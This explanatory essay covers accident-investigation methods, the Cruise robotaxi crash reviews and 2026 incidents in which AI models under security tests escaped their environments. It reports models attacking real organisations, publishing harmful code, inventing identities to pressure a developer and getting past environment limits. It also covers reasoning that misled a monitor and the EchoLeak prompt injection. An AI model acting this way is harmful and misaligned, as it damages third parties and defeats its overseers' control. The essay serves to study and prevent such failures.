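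In Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the investigator examines every *controller*, meaning any person, program or organisation that directs something else. For each one, the investigator asks what it was meant to enforce, how it modelled the situation and what feedback it received.

### An invented example: the broken boiler

A landlord uses a chatbot to take repair requests. One Friday in January, a tenant writes that her boiler has stopped working. The chatbot labels the request "urgent", the landlord's term for repairs due within 24 hours, and sends it to a repair firm. The firm uses "emergency" for 24-hour jobs and "urgent" for jobs due within five working days. Its dispatcher books a plumber for the following Thursday.

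The firm's software replies "accepted", and the chatbot tells the tenant that someone will come within 24 hours. When she writes again on Sunday, the chatbot repeats the promise. On Wednesday night a pipe freezes and bursts.

The landlord asks five whys:

1. Why did the pipe burst? The flat had no heating for five days.
2. Why did it have no heating? The plumber was not coming until Thursday.
3. Why not until Thursday? The dispatcher treated the repair as a five-day job.
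4. Why did the dispatcher do that? The request had the label "urgent".
5. Why did it have that label? The chatbot's instructions say that a broken boiler is "urgent".

The landlord changes the instructions so that the chatbot labels broken boilers "emergency". This will prevent the same accident, but a leaking roof may still get the wrong label. If the repair firm asks the same questions and stops at step 3, it might retrain the dispatcher.

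CAST produces a table instead of a chain.

| Controller | What it was meant to enforce | What it assumed | What feedback it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A repair within 24 hours | "Urgent" means 24 hours | "Accepted", with no date |
| Dispatcher | A repair within the limit for each label | "Urgent" means five working days | The label and the address, but not the tenant's message |
| Landlord's repairs manager | The firm's compliance with the 24-hour limit | The firm was meeting the limit | A monthly report that 98% of urgent jobs were on time, by the firm's five-day limit |
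| Repair firm's contract manager | Agreement with the landlord on what the labels mean | The landlord used the firm's definitions | No complaints, because tenants complained to the landlord |

The five whys explained the delay but not why nobody noticed it. The last column of the table shows that no one who knew about the 24-hour promise saw the booked date. If the firm's software returned that date, the chatbot could compare it with the promise and raise an alarm. This check would catch a mismatch in any label, including labels nobody has thought about.

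A skilled investigator could get further with the five whys by asking why the two companies defined "urgent" differently. But the missing date would still be easy to overlook, because it belongs to a different chain of causes.

Investigators using Reason's model would do better, because they would treat the dispatcher and the monthly report as defences and ask why both failed. But they could go wrong by assuming that defences fail independently. If each defence independently missed one mislabelled job in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. Here both relied on the same five-day limit, so they missed the same jobs.

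CAST takes longer, and it doesn't rank the weaknesses it finds or determine who should pay for them. It also requires access to both companies. Working alone, the landlord could fill in the rows for the chatbot and its own manager but would have to guess at the other two rows.

### Why investigations stop early

Any chain of causes can be traced further back, so an investigator has to decide where to stop. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1990 that investigators use practical and subjective rules for this. They tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of fault that they know how to fix. Where they stop also depends on whether they want to explain the accident, blame someone or prevent the next one. The landlord stopped at the chatbot's instructions, which could be corrected in a minute.

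Investigations also tend to stop once they find a person's error. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2017) contrasts an older view, in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a newer one, in which the investigator starts from the error and asks how the person's tools, tasks and organisation contributed to it. In the dispatcher's case, the investigator would ask why the screen left out the tenant's message. Some official investigations do go further than the person's error. In Tempe, the NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators.

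An investigator may also lack the authority to examine both sides of a handoff. The repair firm doesn't have to show the landlord its dispatcher's screen, so the landlord's report may say only that the firm booked the wrong date.

The choice of method can have a similar effect. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several causes combine along a path to the accident. They conclude that the model's assumptions shape which causes an investigator finds, and therefore which problems an organisation fixes. They studied what the manuals recommend, so their paper does not show how closely investigators follow those recommendations.

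Organisations also don't always fix what they find. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010), a follow-up study, notes that earlier research had blamed cognitive and political biases for this. It adds that the factors investigators look for in other people's work, using modern accident models, also affect their own investigations. Like the dispatcher, an investigator may have a tight deadline and pressure from a manager.

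Another accident may not reveal what a method misses, because people often explain a major accident in hindsight as fitting the theory they already had, as Reiman and Rollenhagen point out. Comparing methods is one way to address this. In 2008, Sweden's nuclear regulator published *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a survey of alternatives to the method the country's nuclear industry had used since the 1990s.

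### Two reviews of the Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the next lane and fled. A driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Two outside firms reviewed the case for Cruise, which published both reports in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause of the taxi's behaviour. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators and other officials.

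Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. It concluded that the taxi moved again because its software misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision, and the planned response to a side collision was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The software that classified collisions relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the data gave the wrong location for her.

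A map error contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled that lane's edge. The tracking error looks like a handoff failure inside the car, because one part of the software relied on a position that another part could no longer supply accurately.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm found that more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and staff didn't mention the dragging.

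The law firm blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, writing that "there was no captain of the ship". It did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone.

Exponent's engineers traced the taxi's movement to its software, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers traced the poor disclosure to Cruise's management. Both can be right, since they were answering different questions. But neither firm examined Cruise's safety practices, because Exponent's brief excluded the company's overall safety systems and culture, and Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to people with engineering expertise. A task split between two companies can be missed in much the same way.

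Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, read the two reports together and drew attention to two handoffs in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The first was between the taxi and the contractors in Arizona who assisted Cruise's vehicles remotely. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over without waiting for their guidance.

The second was between those contractors and the crisis team in San Francisco. One contractor later described seeing the pedestrian on the taxi's hood and hearing the bumps, and another saw the taxi pulling over. Yet Cruise classed the crash as minor for the first two hours, and most of the company learned of the dragging only when an engineer posted a message at 3:45 the next morning. Koopman found no explanation in either report for this gap. He recommends that a response plan specify each handoff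 and the information to be passed on, and that the remote staff keep a log.

Quinn Emanuel found a similar problem with the video. The full recording was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the taxi's other data.

Koopman had only the two reports as evidence, and Cruise had redacted much of Exponent's. Quinn Emanuel could not supply the missing evidence because it learned about the two contractors only after Cruise had made large staff cuts in December. One contractor declined an interview and the other did not reply.

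### The evidence a handoff investigation needs

Investigators of AI incidents need some records that older accident manuals don't cover. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from training and design. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply that the agent has a human mind.

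They then list the records that would help test each kind of cause. The table below adapts their list to handoffs and adds approvals, an identifier shared between companies, and the party that usually holds each item.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and log of changes | Whether an update preceded the failure | Developer |
| Configuration, such as the randomness settings | How to replay the run under the same conditions | Developer and integrator |
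| System prompts | Which standing instructions the model had | Each company holds its own |
| The user's request and the model's reasoning and answer | What the model received and what it did with it | Developer, integrator or deployer, depending on the product |
| Tool calls, results and error messages | Whether a tool failed or the model misread its result | Integrator and the tool's supplier |
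| Permissions and approvals | Who allowed an action and what they could see at the time | Deployer |
| An identifier that follows the request | Which records at different companies belong together | Nobody, unless the companies agreed on one |

The last item is easy to overlook. The landlord's chatbot and the repair firm's software each gave the boiler repair a number, but neither recorded the other's. For one repair, somebody can match the records by address and date, but matching them is much harder when an AI product passes thousands of similar requests a minute between companies.

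Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to show how much information investigators can lack. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. Public notices describe what happened but not why. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences. Even the written reasoning would not be conclusive, because it does not always match how a model reached its answer.

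Change logs matter because changes that look harmless individually can cause a fault together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company later said the problem may have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial. An investigator who tested each change separately might have found no fault.

Many of these records don't last long. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. Short retention does protect users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a company can extend if an incident needs investigation, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

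### What companies disclose

Manifold Security, an AI security vendor, keeps a ledger of public reports of AI agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents (about 14) and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven).

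Manifold has a commercial interest in showing that companies handle such incidents badly, and "fully disclosed" is its own judgment. The 70 days also include any time before the company noticed what its agent had done, and some companies may have waited to disclose an incident until they had fixed a weakness that others could exploit. But the ledger leaves out incidents that never became public, so the share of all incidents with a disclosed cause is probably lower than 24%.

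The delay matters for handoffs because other companies may hold part of the evidence. If a supplier keeps logs for only 30 days and first hears of an incident from a public notice on day 70, it will already have deleted its logs of the incident.

### Blameless review

In a *blameless review*, the people involved describe what they did and knew, on the understanding that their employer will not punish them for honest mistakes. Many software companies use such reviews. Similarly, American pilots can report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA scheme, and the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty if they report within ten days.

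This is especially useful at handoffs, because only the people on each side know what they assumed about the other. The repair firm's dispatcher may have wondered for months why so many "urgent" jobs were broken boilers. He is more likely to say so if he won't be fired for it.

The tenant with the flooded flat wants somebody to answer for the damage, and "we don't assign blame" can sound to her like a way of avoiding that. A company could also use a blameless review to protect senior managers who ignored warnings.

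Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that after the crash, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The executives may have deserved it, and the company could hardly regain regulators' trust with the same leaders. But Quinn Emanuel lost witnesses to the wider layoffs, including people who had worked at the scene. A company that intends to dismiss people should at least record their accounts first.

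A blameless review can protect individuals without protecting the company. The repair firm could promise not to punish its dispatcher for an honest mistake and still compensate the tenant. The promise should not cover people who hide evidence or knowingly take serious risks, though it may be hard to tell in advance which mistakes were honest.

Another approach is to separate the safety investigation from the legal case. In the United States, people who sue for damages cannot use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence, although they can use many of the facts its staff collect. That makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but it doesn't remove their fear of lawsuits, because the facts alone may be damaging.

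### The case for an independent investigator

Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors. The firm interviewed none of the regulators who said Cruise had withheld information, and its report was confidential until Cruise chose to release it. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. Quinn Emanuel severely criticised Cruise's leadership, so a company's own review can find serious fault with the company, but the company still decides what the review covers and whether anyone else sees it.

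Some AI developers have invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine their incidents, but an invited expert can see only what the company provides. The EU's reporting rules for high-risk AI also rely on the provider to investigate first, even though its product may be at fault.

An independent body with legal powers over every party could order them all to preserve records, and could itself interview staff on both sides and arrange a joint replay. For the broken boiler, it could fill in all four rows of the CAST table. Transport already has bodies like this, including the NTSB, but most AI products fall outside their remit.

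Such a body would need staff who understand many kinds of AI product, and it would have to protect trade secrets and users' private data. A supplier in another country might ignore its orders. It could also be slow. The NTSB took about 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, and in that time a developer might replace a language model several times. The body would therefore need the power to make a developer keep a copy of the old model.

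These costs make sense for deaths and large-scale harm, but not for smaller failures such as a burst pipe. For those, companies can write a joint review into their contracts and require both sides to keep logs for the same period, use a shared identifier for each request and help with a replay. A landlord could probably get a local repair firm to agree to this, but a small hospital would struggle to get the same terms from a large AI developer.

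## The 2026 test-environment breaches and their changing diagnosis

In 2026, AI models from four developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests run by the contractor Irregular. These tests took place before the models were released to customers. The breaches are a good case to study because outsiders can follow how the diagnosis changed, which is rarely possible. Anthropic published three accounts within six weeks, along with the transcript of one run, and Irregular published its own postmortem.

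### What happened

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers use them to find out how much a model could help an attacker. To measure what its models could do, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that normally block such attacks. It told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. In a few runs, the models left the simulated network and attacked organisations unrelated to the test.

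According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a different test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and had found three incidents by 24 July. It informed Irregular on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August.

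| Anthropic model | What went wrong | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | It copied user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | It published harmful code on a public software registry | Fifteen outside systems ran the code, and the model got into a security company's database | The run timed out |
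| An internal research model | Its target shut down, and it took other machines nearby for part of the exercise | It broke into a company's system and copied files | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and searched elsewhere | It took control of an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its budget |

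The other developers have published less. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's account of a model that attacked a real website because its domain matched the fictional target's name. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, and that a Meta model hacked a real outside service. Irregular told the developers about the breaches in late July, but they disclosed them separately over seven weeks, with Google last.

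### Who should have checked the connection

Anthropic wrote its prompts assuming that Irregular's environment was sealed, but it was open. Anthropic says that neither company knew of the mismatch until July and that a "misunderstanding" between them caused it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Whether to allow access therefore depended on the test, and the two companies had to agree on it for each one.

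At a conference on 3 November 2026, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg quotes him saying "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended". If Anthropic asked for a sealed environment and Irregular failed to provide one, this was a component failure as well as a handoff failure, like the wrong units in the Mars Climate Orbiter's software. If nobody specified the setting, it was only a handoff failure. Neither company has published the instructions they exchanged, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

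Either company could have found the fault by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment before the first run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic explained why it had not done so. It had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had spent the spring strengthening its own security, but that work left out evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

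Irregular says it runs thousands of simulations for each release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Ordinary security monitoring helps little because the models are supposed to attack in these tests, so nearly everything they do looks suspicious. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Anthropic's own figures are similar. Its first review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 10,000 of those transcripts would have had only about a 36% chance of including any of the six. But an open connection is there whether or not a model uses it, so checking the connection once would have been much more effective than reading thousands of transcripts.

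### One issue or several incidents

The companies disagree about how many separate incidents occurred. Irregular says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". In that scenario, the model helped a malicious employee access a company's data. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't match a real one, but its staff missed the obscure domain in this case.

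Anthropic counted three incidents in July, each in a different fictional scenario, and the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. Irregular's description fits the Opus 4.7 incident and the one OpenAI described, because both involved a matching name. It doesn't fit the incidents involving Mythos 5 and the research model, which had other causes. Irregular's postmortem also refers to "issues" in the plural and says it focuses mainly on one incident, so its details don't fully support its summary. The open connection is the only fault known to be common to all of Anthropic's incidents.

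If there was one issue, the obvious explanation is that a supplier made a mistake and has since corrected it. Constantin concludes this, attributing the breaches more to supplier management than to what the models can do. Irregular also plays down the models' part, arguing that the real website was poorly protected and that most leading models could easily have exploited it.

Anthropic's count reflects worse on both companies because it implies that Irregular left more than one test open to the internet, and that Anthropic's models found several ways to do harm once they had access. The counts can both be correct if Irregular is counting faults in its environment and Anthropic is counting the attacks that followed. Irregular's count is then the one needed to prevent a repeat of the fault, while Anthropic's is needed to understand how the models behave.

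The fourth incident also shows how long the problem lasted, because in January the model used the same route to the internet that the research model later used. Bloomberg quotes Lahav as saying that the problem "was solved during the same day where everything happened", but he can only have meant the day somebody identified it.

### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic reasoned that it had told the models to attack a target and told them they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. But it criticised Mythos 5 for how far it went, and was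 somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming poor operational security and two problems in the models, though it called the investigation preliminary. On 9 September, Anthropic defined the two problems in a much longer assessment. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. *Recklessness* means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

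Anthropic also said its first account was flawed because it had made strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

### The evidence for the new diagnosis

Anthropic's researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified its surroundings as real in only three cases, or 1%. It had treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

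The gap is striking, but it doesn't measure bias alone. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether the evidence was real, while nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. Mythos 5 had also read Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access, which the fresh copies had not. That statement gave it a reason to doubt evidence to the contrary, so part of the gap probably comes from the prompt.

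The researchers also *resampled* the run, replaying it from chosen points and sometimes editing what the model had seen. This is stronger evidence because the original prompt stays in place and only the edited part changes. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful code, signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model called it real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of reruns whether or not it saw those signs.

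Only a blunt statement made a large difference. When the researchers inserted a line saying the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned that route every time, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues largely because it has already started.

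Resampling also weakened one of the reassuring findings from July, that the research model had stopped after recognising a real company. When the researchers restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% it said it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the system from 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

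Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake, much the same mistake the July investigation had made. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### The limits of the evidence

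Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses. Written reasoning can be incomplete, and models' answers change with the wording of the question. An edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original test. The reruns also start partway through a transcript, so a model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour. Other language models graded most of the results, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

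The researchers also used tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity. These gave weak signs that Mythos 5 was less certain than it claimed, but Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own.

All of this comes from Anthropic investigating its own models. The September conclusion is less favourable to the company than the July one, which makes it somewhat easier to believe, but outsiders can check only the one transcript the company released.

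### The search for further incidents

The July review covered only runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and it used AI agents to search them. It missed a group of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, which Anthropic had invited to investigate. The fourth incident was in these transcripts.

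Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The July search had stopped too early, but Anthropic could learn this only by checking runs it had assumed were safe.

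The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that companies must report an incident only once they know about it, and that few developers could afford a search of this size. A company that doesn't search may therefore miss incidents and have no duty to report them.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by mid-November 2026, so the September diagnosis has not yet been independently confirmed. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers how the company uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation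 of the hacking incidents.

### Rival causes or joint causes?

Under the but-for test, misconfiguration and model behaviour are joint causes, because changing either could have prevented harm. News reports tended to present them as competing explanations. The table lists changes that would probably have prevented at least one of Anthropic's four incidents.

| Change | Incidents it would probably have prevented | Who could have made it |
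|---|---|---|
| Seal the environment | All four | Irregular |
| Choose a name that no real company used | Opus 4.7 | Irregular |
| Keep the target running for the whole test | Research model | Irregular, which built the environment |
| State which systems were off limits | Opus 4.7 | Anthropic |
| Provide a working command for giving up | Early Opus 4.6 and research model | Anthropic |
| Train the model to be more cautious | Mythos 5 | Anthropic |

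Some of these diagnoses are better supported than others. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it, so "misconfiguration" covers mistakes by both companies. In reruns where the instructions let the research model quit without penalty, it always abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target. That target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, but some runs lasted up to 34 hours.

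The evidence for the last row comes partly from other models. Researchers gave Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 the same transcript at the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself. Both declined to continue every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of reruns. The test covered only a single turn, so it doesn't prove that Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would have behaved well throughout.

A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helps distinguish the two causes, because AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model still took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it invented false identities to pressure a software developer. The harmful behaviour therefore did not depend on an accidental connection. A comparison with other models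 in Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* supports the same conclusion. When the models were restarted from one point in that run's transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%.

The AISI result also shows that Irregular's figure of 1 in 10,000 reveals little about the models. It covers all of Irregular's advanced simulations, including the many in which a model had no reason to look beyond the simulated network. It doesn't measure what a model does when its task has become impossible and it can access the internet.

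Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and says it exposed a "second failure" in the models. This ordering is partly a matter of presentation, since an earlier training decision could equally be called the first failure, which the open connection then exposed. Before the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic had decided to leave out of the model's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff had worried the exercises made the model lazy, and they found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

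The two explanations seem to conflict mainly because people use them to assign responsibility. "Misconfiguration" suggests that Irregular was at fault, and "model behaviour" suggests that Anthropic was, much as calling an agent "rogue" suggests that nobody was. But neither company's failure excuses the other's, because Irregular was responsible for sealing its tests when its customers expected that, and Anthropic was responsible both for its models and for checking that what it told the models was true.

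Sealing the environment is the best single measure for preventing accidents in tests, because it works however the model behaves, but it is no use for products that need the internet. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything and other safeguards are switched on. But when Mythos 5 was given simulated ordinary programming tasks that it could not complete within the rules, it tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in none.

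### What the companies changed

Irregular disabled the affected test and plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, in case someone has registered a matching domain, and to have people review more of what the models do.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new rules for the organisations that run them. These organisations should seal the test environment by default, check the seal before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and stop any run that goes outside its limits. For its own tests, Anthropic built software that blocks a model if it tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic has also expanded the training meant to make models accept that a task is impossible.

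One rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open, whereas a model wrongly told that it has no access may conclude that a real website must be simulated.

The rules leave most of the checking to the outside tester. If Anthropic accepts the tester's word that an environment is sealed, it will again depend on the tester not making a mistake, although real-time monitoring would limit the damage. Lahav blamed time pressure for the original error, and the rules add work before each evaluation, but neither company has promised to allow more than the usual 48 to 72 hours.
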